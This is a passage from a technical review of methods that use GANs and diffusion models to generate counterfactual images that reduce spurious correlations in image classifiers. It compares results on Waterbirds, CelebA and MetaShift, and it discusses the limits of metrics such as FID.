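For an attribute with several values, *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests testing whether translating through an intermediate value changes the result. Translating a slide from hospital A to B and then to C should give the same image as translating it directly from A to C. If the tissue's shade differs between the two images, at least one translation has changed something it should have kept.

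Swap success can also be too high. If the judge recognises 99% of translated backgrounds as land but only 93% of real land backgrounds, the translator may be exaggerating land features. *Causal-Adapter* addresses this with a measure called counterfactual latent divergence. The score improves as a translated image moves away from its original class, but not for moving further than real images of the target class.

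*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) found that tiny, unrealistic changes often received good scores, and that several metrics failed to separate good images from bad ones on a more complex dataset. In Waterbirds, a generator could add an invisible pattern that makes an attribute classifier label the background "land" even though the image still shows the sea. Slightly blurring the images before classifying them would expose some of these cases.

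### Why FID misses changed labels

FID, the usual score for realism, uses a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features between real and generated images:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula contains no labels and doesn't compare a translated image with its original. If a translator turned every waterbird into a landbird and enough landbirds into waterbirds to keep the totals the same, FID could be zero even though many of the labels were wrong.

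On biased data, FID can even give the worse translator a better (lower) score, for the same reason that the adversarial loss can. In the digit dataset, a correct translator changes only the zigzag, so its outputs have a different mix of groups from the real images. Its FID is therefore higher than that of a translator that changes the digit whenever it changes the zigzag.

Comparing each translated group with real images of the same group removes this problem, but FID is still insensitive to occasional errors. If 5% of the images in a group show the wrong class and the rest are perfect, the group's mean is off by 5% of the difference between the classes. FID squares that error, which leaves only 0.25% of the squared difference between the classes. Rare groups are also too small for a reliable score, because FID normally uses 2,048 features and 56 photographs can't provide a good estimate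 of how so many features vary together.

FID is still useful for detecting widespread blur or unnatural colours. It should not decide which translator to use.

### Accuracy on real images

The deciding test is worst-group accuracy on real images that neither the translator nor the classifier has trained on. It measures the combined effect of all the faults, including any that nobody thought to look for. Real images are needed because the classifier could score higher on a generated test set by using cues that exist only in generated images.

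The comparison needs two baselines, hand-designed augmentation and resampling without generated images. Another control is to translate each image to the attribute value it already has and add the results to the resampled real images. If this helps as much as changing the backgrounds, the benefit comes from added variation rather than from the swaps. This is plausible, since *From Fake to Real* found that pretraining on generated faces helped even when those faces had the original bias.

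Small groups make accuracy estimates less precise. The Waterbirds validation set used by Goel and colleagues contains 133 waterbirds on land. If a classifier gets 89% of them right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 5 points. The test set has 642 such images, which reduces the margin to about 2.4 points. A comparison of two classifiers is more precise if both are tested on the same images and the disagreements are counted than if only their separate accuracies are compared.

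The developer should also retrain the translator several times, because two translators trained with the same settings can turn out differently. Retraining only the classifier would hide this variation. Finally, the developer should use separate images for reporting the result and for choosing the translator, the synthetic share and the stopping point. With only 133 images in the rarest group, the best of many candidates will often be ahead partly by chance.

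## Latent-space edits and diffusion models in place of StarGAN

Other generators besides StarGAN can change an attribute. An ordinary GAN, which turns random numbers into images, can do it if a developer works out how to change those numbers so that the attribute changes. Diffusion models can do it too, and developers can download large ones already trained on web images.

### Moving through a GAN's latent space

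A GAN turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Similar codes usually give similar images, and moving a code in a suitable direction can change one property of the image. Doubinsky and colleagues added glasses this way.

Ramaswamy and colleagues pick pairs of codes that differ in the spurious attribute but have the same label score. The geometry needs two linear classifiers that take a code as input, one for the label and one for the attribute:

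s_y(z) = n_y · z + b_y

s_a(z) = n_a · z + b_a

Here n_y and n_a are directions of length 1, b_y and b_a are constants, and the sign of each score gives the predicted class. If the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender, a positive s_a might mean "male".

Moving along n_a changes the attribute score, but it also changes the label score unless the two directions are at right angles. Let c = n_y · n_a measure their overlap. Subtracting the overlapping part gives u = n_a − c n_y, which is at right angles to n_y. The second code is then

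z′ = z − [2 s_a(z) / (1 − c²)] u

This move leaves the label score as it was and turns the attribute score into −s_a(z).

If the attribute score is 1 and c is 0.5, moving straight along n_a would lower the label score by 1, which would change the predicted label of an image whose label score was 0.8. The corrected move avoids this but covers a distance of 2.3 instead of 2. With c = 0.9, the distance is 4.6. A strong overlap therefore moves the code far from its starting point, possibly into a region where the GAN produces poor images.

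The method needs labels for both properties to train the two classifiers. An unchanged label score guarantees an unchanged label only if the label classifier is right. To edit a real photograph, the developer first has to find a latent code that reproduces it, and any detail the GAN can't reproduce is lost at this step.

### A direction found without attribute labels

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, find the direction without attribute labels. In their main example, a smile classifier for celebrity photographs was right on 95.4% of smiling women but only 70.1% of smiling men.

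Their method makes use of the bias. A linear classifier trained to detect smiling from latent codes also learns to use gender, because the two are correlated in the training data. How much it uses gender depends on the strength of the regularisation. Training the classifier twice, with different strengths, gives two directions, w₁ and w₂, that mix smiling and gender in different proportions. Subtracting a multiple of one from a multiple of the other can cancel the smile:

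n = c₁w₁ − c₂w₂

For example, suppose w₁ has a weight of 0.5 on smiling and 0.4 on gender, while w₂ has 1.0 and 0.4. Then 2w₁ − w₂ has no weight on smiling and 0.4 on gender.

In practice, nobody can determine these weights from the directions, so Zhang and colleagues try many values of c₁ and c₂, edit a few images with each combination, and keep one that leaves the smile unchanged. The check can be done by a person or with a pretrained model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable combination exists, but the proof assumes that some of the numbers in each code depend only on the label and the rest only on the attribute.

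For each photograph, the method then edits the image by moving its latent code a random amount in each direction, and trains a network to give the original and edited images similar features. This resembles CAMEL's consistency loss, but the random amounts cover a range of appearances instead of a single swap. A linear classifier then learns the label from those features.

Zhang and colleagues report fairer classifiers with no loss of accuracy on two face datasets, and also tested the method on photos of dogs and cats. Without attribute labels, the method can't distinguish a spurious property from useful evidence that correlates with the label. Someone still has to look at the edited images and decide whether the classifier should ignore what changed.

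### How a diffusion model generates and edits an image

Diffusion models such as DR-Diff learn to predict the noise ε that training has added to a real image z₀. The noisy image is

z_t = √ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step t increases, so the image gradually disappears. The model receives the noisy image, the step and usually a text description. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion, which most of the experiments below use, works on a compressed version of the image and converts the result back to pixels at the end.

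To edit a real photograph, a developer can add only part of the noise and then remove it, guided by a new description. Less noise preserves more of the original. A developer can also use inpainting, which adds noise only inside a chosen area and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Yadav and colleagues repainted Waterbirds backgrounds this way.

A developer can also generate a new image for a rare group from a description such as "a waterbird on land", instead of editing an existing one. Ktena and colleagues did this with skin conditions and tissue slides. New images can show birds and poses that the training set lacks, but whether they show the right class depends entirely on the generator. An edit can keep the real bird or the real background.

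### Replacing the bird instead of the background

StarGAN keeps the real bird and generates a new background. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, in *DDB*, do the opposite. Their method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, makes a waterbird on land by painting a waterbird over a landbird. It can therefore draw on the many land backgrounds that appear behind landbirds. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and choose the images in each class with the lowest loss. Most of these should come from the common groups.
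2. Teach Stable Diffusion a new word for each class. This technique, textual inversion, leaves the image generator unchanged and learns only the numbers that represent the word, using 20 to 40 images.
3. Find the bird's outline with LangSAM, a model that marks the part of an image matching a text description.
4. Repaint the area inside the outline using the new word for the other class.
5. Discard images that fail either of two tests. The ordinary classifier's probability for the old class must fall below its average for that class, and the repainted area must contribute enough to the prediction of the new class.
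6. Retrain the classifier on the real images and the remaining generated ones.

The first step works well for landbirds, where 1,292 of the 1,300 chosen images have a land background. It works badly for people without blond hair, because men and women are about equally common in that class. Women make up 5,125 of the 12,000 chosen images, and giving them blond hair adds to the already large group of blond women.

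The next table compares worst-group accuracy with that of two methods that don't use a generator. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the classifier's last layer, using equal numbers of real images from each group. DaC combines parts of different real images. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs. In the training images, cats appear with sofas and beds, while dogs appear with benches and bikes.

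| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DaC | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing, nothing discarded | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

Diffusion Driven Balancing's generated images helped most on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, it only matched DFR, a much simpler method. However, DFR trains on group-labeled images, while Diffusion Driven Balancing uses validation group labels mainly to choose its settings.

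The Waterbirds result is also less stable than the 0.1-point margin given by Yazdan Parast and colleagues suggests, because their three runs repeat only the final training. When they changed the number of images used to learn the new words, worst-group accuracy was 90.5% with 10 images, 89.9% with 20, 93.0% with 30 and 90.3% with 40, and the figure they report as their result is the highest of these.

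Discarding images helped most on CelebA, where it added four points. LangSAM had trouble finding the hair of people who were bald or wore hats. In MetaShift, 299 of the 400 dogs repainted as cats failed the tests, because many of the photographs showed a very small dog or none at all. On Waterbirds, 924 of 2,412 images failed. Some of those may have been correct, because the classifier used to test them is biased and can still predict "landbird" for a correctly generated waterbird when the background is land.

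### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on each group

Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, generate complete new images. They compare four ways of doing so:

- **Plain Stable Diffusion** receives a description of the class and the attribute, with no further training.
- **LoRA** trains a small set of additional weights on images from one group and leaves the original weights unchanged.
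- **DreamBooth** teaches the model a special word for a subject. Developers normally use it for a single subject, such as one particular dog, with three to five photographs. Here each model learned from 100 images of a group.
- **Clustered DreamBooth** first sorts each group into clusters of similar images, then trains one model per cluster.

Each method produced 5,000 images per group. CLIP then scored how well each image matched its class and how closely it resembled the real images of its group, and the best 75% were used for training. As in *From Fake to Real*, the classifier was trained first on the generated images and then on the real ones. The second stage changed only the last layer, to keep the real images from restoring the bias.

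The experiments used the standard datasets and much more biased versions, in which 99.9% of the training images belonged to the common groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the standard version, then on the 99.9% version. UTKFace contains 20,000 faces, with gender as the label and age as the spurious attribute.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% / 29.0% | 47.8% / 31.7% | 74.3% / 31.0% |
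| Group DRO | 91.4% / 23.5% | 88.9% / 27.2% | 81.6% / 30.5% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6% / 69.9% | 76.4% / 77.1% | 62.0% / 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% / 61.5% | 82.3% / 73.5% | 68.6% / 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% / 82.4% | 82.1% / 78.8% | 57.9% / 66.9% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% / 84.2% | 84.1% / 81.8% | 76.0% / 60.5% |

On the standard versions, group DRO did better than every generator. With the stronger bias, it did worse than ordinary training because it had almost no images of the rare groups. The generators lost much less accuracy, which is the best evidence here for using a pretrained model.

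In the 99.9% version, the rare groups were too small for fine-tuning, so Basu and colleagues used models fine-tuned on common groups. To generate blond men, for example, they took a model fine-tuned on blond women and prompted it for a man. This can work because Stable Diffusion had already learned what men look like from other images. They got more accurate results when they left the special DreamBooth word out of the prompt.

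This approach failed on UTKFace, where plain Stable Diffusion did best in the 99.9% version. Many images the fine-tuned models produced for the rare groups were irrelevant or looked unlike those in the dataset. Even on the standard version, only Clustered DreamBooth did better than ordinary training, and only by 1.7 points. A single DreamBooth model produced images of girls with similar ages and backgrounds, which may explain its low score of 57.9%.

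Freezing most of the classifier during the second stage also seems important. When Basu and colleagues replaced that stage with group DRO on the 99.9% version of CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 64.4%.

Clustered DreamBooth gave the best results but required training many models. With three clusters per group on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA, it needed 12 and 80 models, respectively.

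### Clusters in place of recorded groups

SAGE needs neither group labels nor a balanced validation set. Instead of recorded attribute values, Luo and colleagues use clusters of images with similar CLIP features. They use LoRA to fine-tune one Stable Diffusion model on all the images and teach it a separate word for each cluster. Each prompt combines a class with a cluster, such as "a photo of a waterbird" plus the word for a cluster that happens to contain forests.

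SAGE generates as many images as the training set contains. It chooses clusters with probability inversely proportional to their size, so a cluster of 25 photographs receives 20 times as many new images as a cluster of 500. Two clusters can contain nearly the same kind of picture, and SAGE would then generate too many images of that kind, so it first merges clusters whose words have become similar.

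A second generated set contains the same number of images from every merged cluster. Luo and colleagues use it for DFR, in place of the balanced real images that DFR normally requires. The table shows each set's effect on worst-group accuracy separately.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Real images and plain Stable Diffusion images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
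| Real images and SAGE images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real images, then last layer on the balanced generated set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Real images and SAGE images, then last layer on the balanced generated set | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Retraining the last layer accounts for most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA. With that step included, adding SAGE images to the main training set raises worst-group accuracy by only 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.1 on CelebA, compared with 5.7 on MetaShift. Apparently, the earlier layers had already learned useful features of birds and hair, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background or gender.

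Accuracy varied noticeably with the size of the balanced set. On Waterbirds, it was 84.1% with 312 images, 88.6% with 468 and 85.9% with 624. On MetaShift, the smallest set gave 62.6%, worse than not retraining. The table shows the best size for each dataset. A developer without group labels has no direct way to tell which size is best.

The generated set beat balanced real images on CelebA, 82.6% to 62.8%, but the comparison is unfair to the real images. DFR normally draws several balanced samples and uses regularisation, whereas Luo and colleagues drew one sample and did not use regularisation. Published results for DFR on CelebA are around 88%.

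Clusters also don't always correspond to groups. A small cluster may contain an unusual pose or lighting instead of a rare combination of label and attribute, and SAGE would generate more of those images as well.

### Correlations learned from the web

StarGAN can learn misleading correlations from the classifier's training set. A pretrained diffusion model also brings correlations from the web images it was trained on. A developer can count the images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, but usually can't count such images in Stable Diffusion's training data.

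Basu and colleagues found that explicitly requesting a waterbird on land still often produced a water background, though they don't report how often. Qraitem and colleagues had avoided the problem with very specific descriptions, such as a flamingo on pavement, but this requires knowing which species and backgrounds to name.

These errors have the same effect as swaps that fail in one direction. If 60% of the requests for waterbirds on land produced water backgrounds instead, a classifier that used only the background would be right on 65% of the images in an otherwise balanced set. It would be right on 50% if every request had worked.

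The filter may also miss the mistake. In the 99.9% version, Basu and colleagues had too few images of the rare groups to measure resemblance, so they used the CLIP score to check only the class. An image of a waterbird on water would pass as an example of a waterbird on land.

Editing carries a similar risk. If a model learned from web images in which few blond people were men, an instruction to turn a blond woman into a man might also darken her hair, making the label "blond" wrong. The Waterbirds observations concern new images, so they don't show how often this happens in edits. Inpainting limits the problem when the label and the attribute occupy separate areas of the image, but gender and hair colour both affect the hair.

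Fine-tuning reduces the influence of the web images but restores the influence of the training set. LoRA raised worst-group accuracy from 74.6% to 86.5% on the standard version of Waterbirds, but lowered it from 69.9% to 61.5% on the 99.9% version. Accuracy may have dropped there because the diffusion model, fine-tuned almost entirely on waterbirds over water, became even more likely to add water when asked for land.

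### Edits that follow the classifier's mistakes

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses the classifier to find the spurious attribute, so nobody has to name it or label it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the method. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.)

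Suppose a classifier detects smiles by relying on a copyright tag that usually appears in pictures of smiling people. CFKD uses a diffusion model to edit a picture until the classifier's prediction changes. For this classifier, the easiest edit is to add or remove the tag. A teacher (a person or another model) then checks whether the expression has changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture goes into the training set with its original label. After retraining on such pictures, the classifier relies less on the tag, and further edits start to change the mouth.

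Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. They measured average group accuracy, the mean accuracy across the four groups, which can hide a very poor result on one of them. For comparison, the table includes RR-ClArC, which penalises a classifier for being sensitive to the spurious attribute and requires group labels.

| Label | Spurious attribute | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
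| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in a tissue slide | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The first four tests used only 1,000 images each, with a correlation of 0.96 between label and attribute, so the two agree in 98% of images when both are evenly split.

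CFKD also worked when the correlation was perfect and the rare groups were empty, where methods such as DFR can't be used. Bender and colleagues showed this on the squares and the copyright tags. Both are favourable cases, because the attribute is simple and occupies a separate part of the picture.

The teacher also made the task easier, because in most experiments it was a classifier trained on extra data without the spurious correlation. It could therefore have been trained on images of a group that was missing from the main training set. A developer with such data could also train the final classifier on it. A human expert would be a more realistic teacher, but the test with a person used only the squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The teacher needs to be accurate, since the classifier did no better than chance when the teacher answered at random.

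The editing method also mattered. On the tissue slides, CFKD reached 78.7% with its own editor, SCE, but between 48.4% and 55.3% with three earlier editors, which was no better than the uncorrected classifier.

### A second test by two of the same authors

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares CFKD with four other methods on nine versions of the same five datasets. Delzer and Bender also worked on the CFKD paper, so the study isn't an independent check.

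CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. However, its results on five versions match those in the earlier paper to the decimal place, which suggests that the two papers share the same runs. The other four versions have one rare group instead of two. CFKD came first on two of them and was just behind RR-ClArC on the squares.

CFKD failed on the remaining one, a version of the tissue slides. Its average group accuracy was 75.4%, the same as the uncorrected classifier's, while DFR reached 81.8%. Its worst-group accuracy was the lowest of any method at 36.2%, compared with 42.1% before correction and 75.6% with group DRO. The average was also misleading on the other version of the slides, where CFKD was only 2.6 points below RR-ClArC on average but had a worst-group accuracy of 45.9%, against 68.7%.

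The conditions were difficult for methods that use real images of the rare groups. Except for the follicles, each rare group had eight training and two validation images. DFR had only 32 images for retraining the last layer, and the classifier had often already memorised them. CFKD had the advantage of a teacher trained on balanced data.

The study does support the case for methods that need no group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to recover the groups by clustering maps of the image areas the classifier used. This worked well for the squares, but on the blond-hair dataset it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. SAGE clusters a different kind of feature, so it may not fail in the same way, but the result shows that clusters can follow an unintended property.

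### What changes when StarGAN is replaced

The alternatives differ most in the labels they need and in how much the developer has to train.

| Method | Attribute labels | What the developer trains or supplies |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | Every training image | One translator |
| Latent pairs | Enough images to train an attribute classifier | A GAN and two linear classifiers |
| Combined latent directions | None | A GAN and a way to check the label |
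| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Validation images | New words for Stable Diffusion |
| DreamBooth or LoRA by group | Every training image | At least one fine-tuned model per group |
| SAGE | None | One fine-tuned model and a set of clusters |
| CFKD | None | A diffusion model and a reliable teacher |

It is harder to say which generator gives the most accurate classifier, because the experiments on Diffusion Driven Balancing, fine-tuning by group, SAGE and CFKD don't include StarGAN as a baseline. SAGE's 89.5% and DreamBooth's 89.3% are almost the same as the 89.1% that Goel and colleagues reported for CAMEL with CycleGAN. But comparing results across papers is unreliable, since even ordinary training on Waterbirds ranges from 63.7% to 74.6% in the tables above.

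A fair test would give StarGAN and a diffusion editor the same photographs and target distribution, train the same classifier on each set of results, and count how many labels each editor changed. The Waterbirds experiments above used versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, all released in 2022. Newer editors may follow instructions more closely, so the failed requests for waterbirds on land are weak evidence of how often a model from 2026 would make the same mistake.
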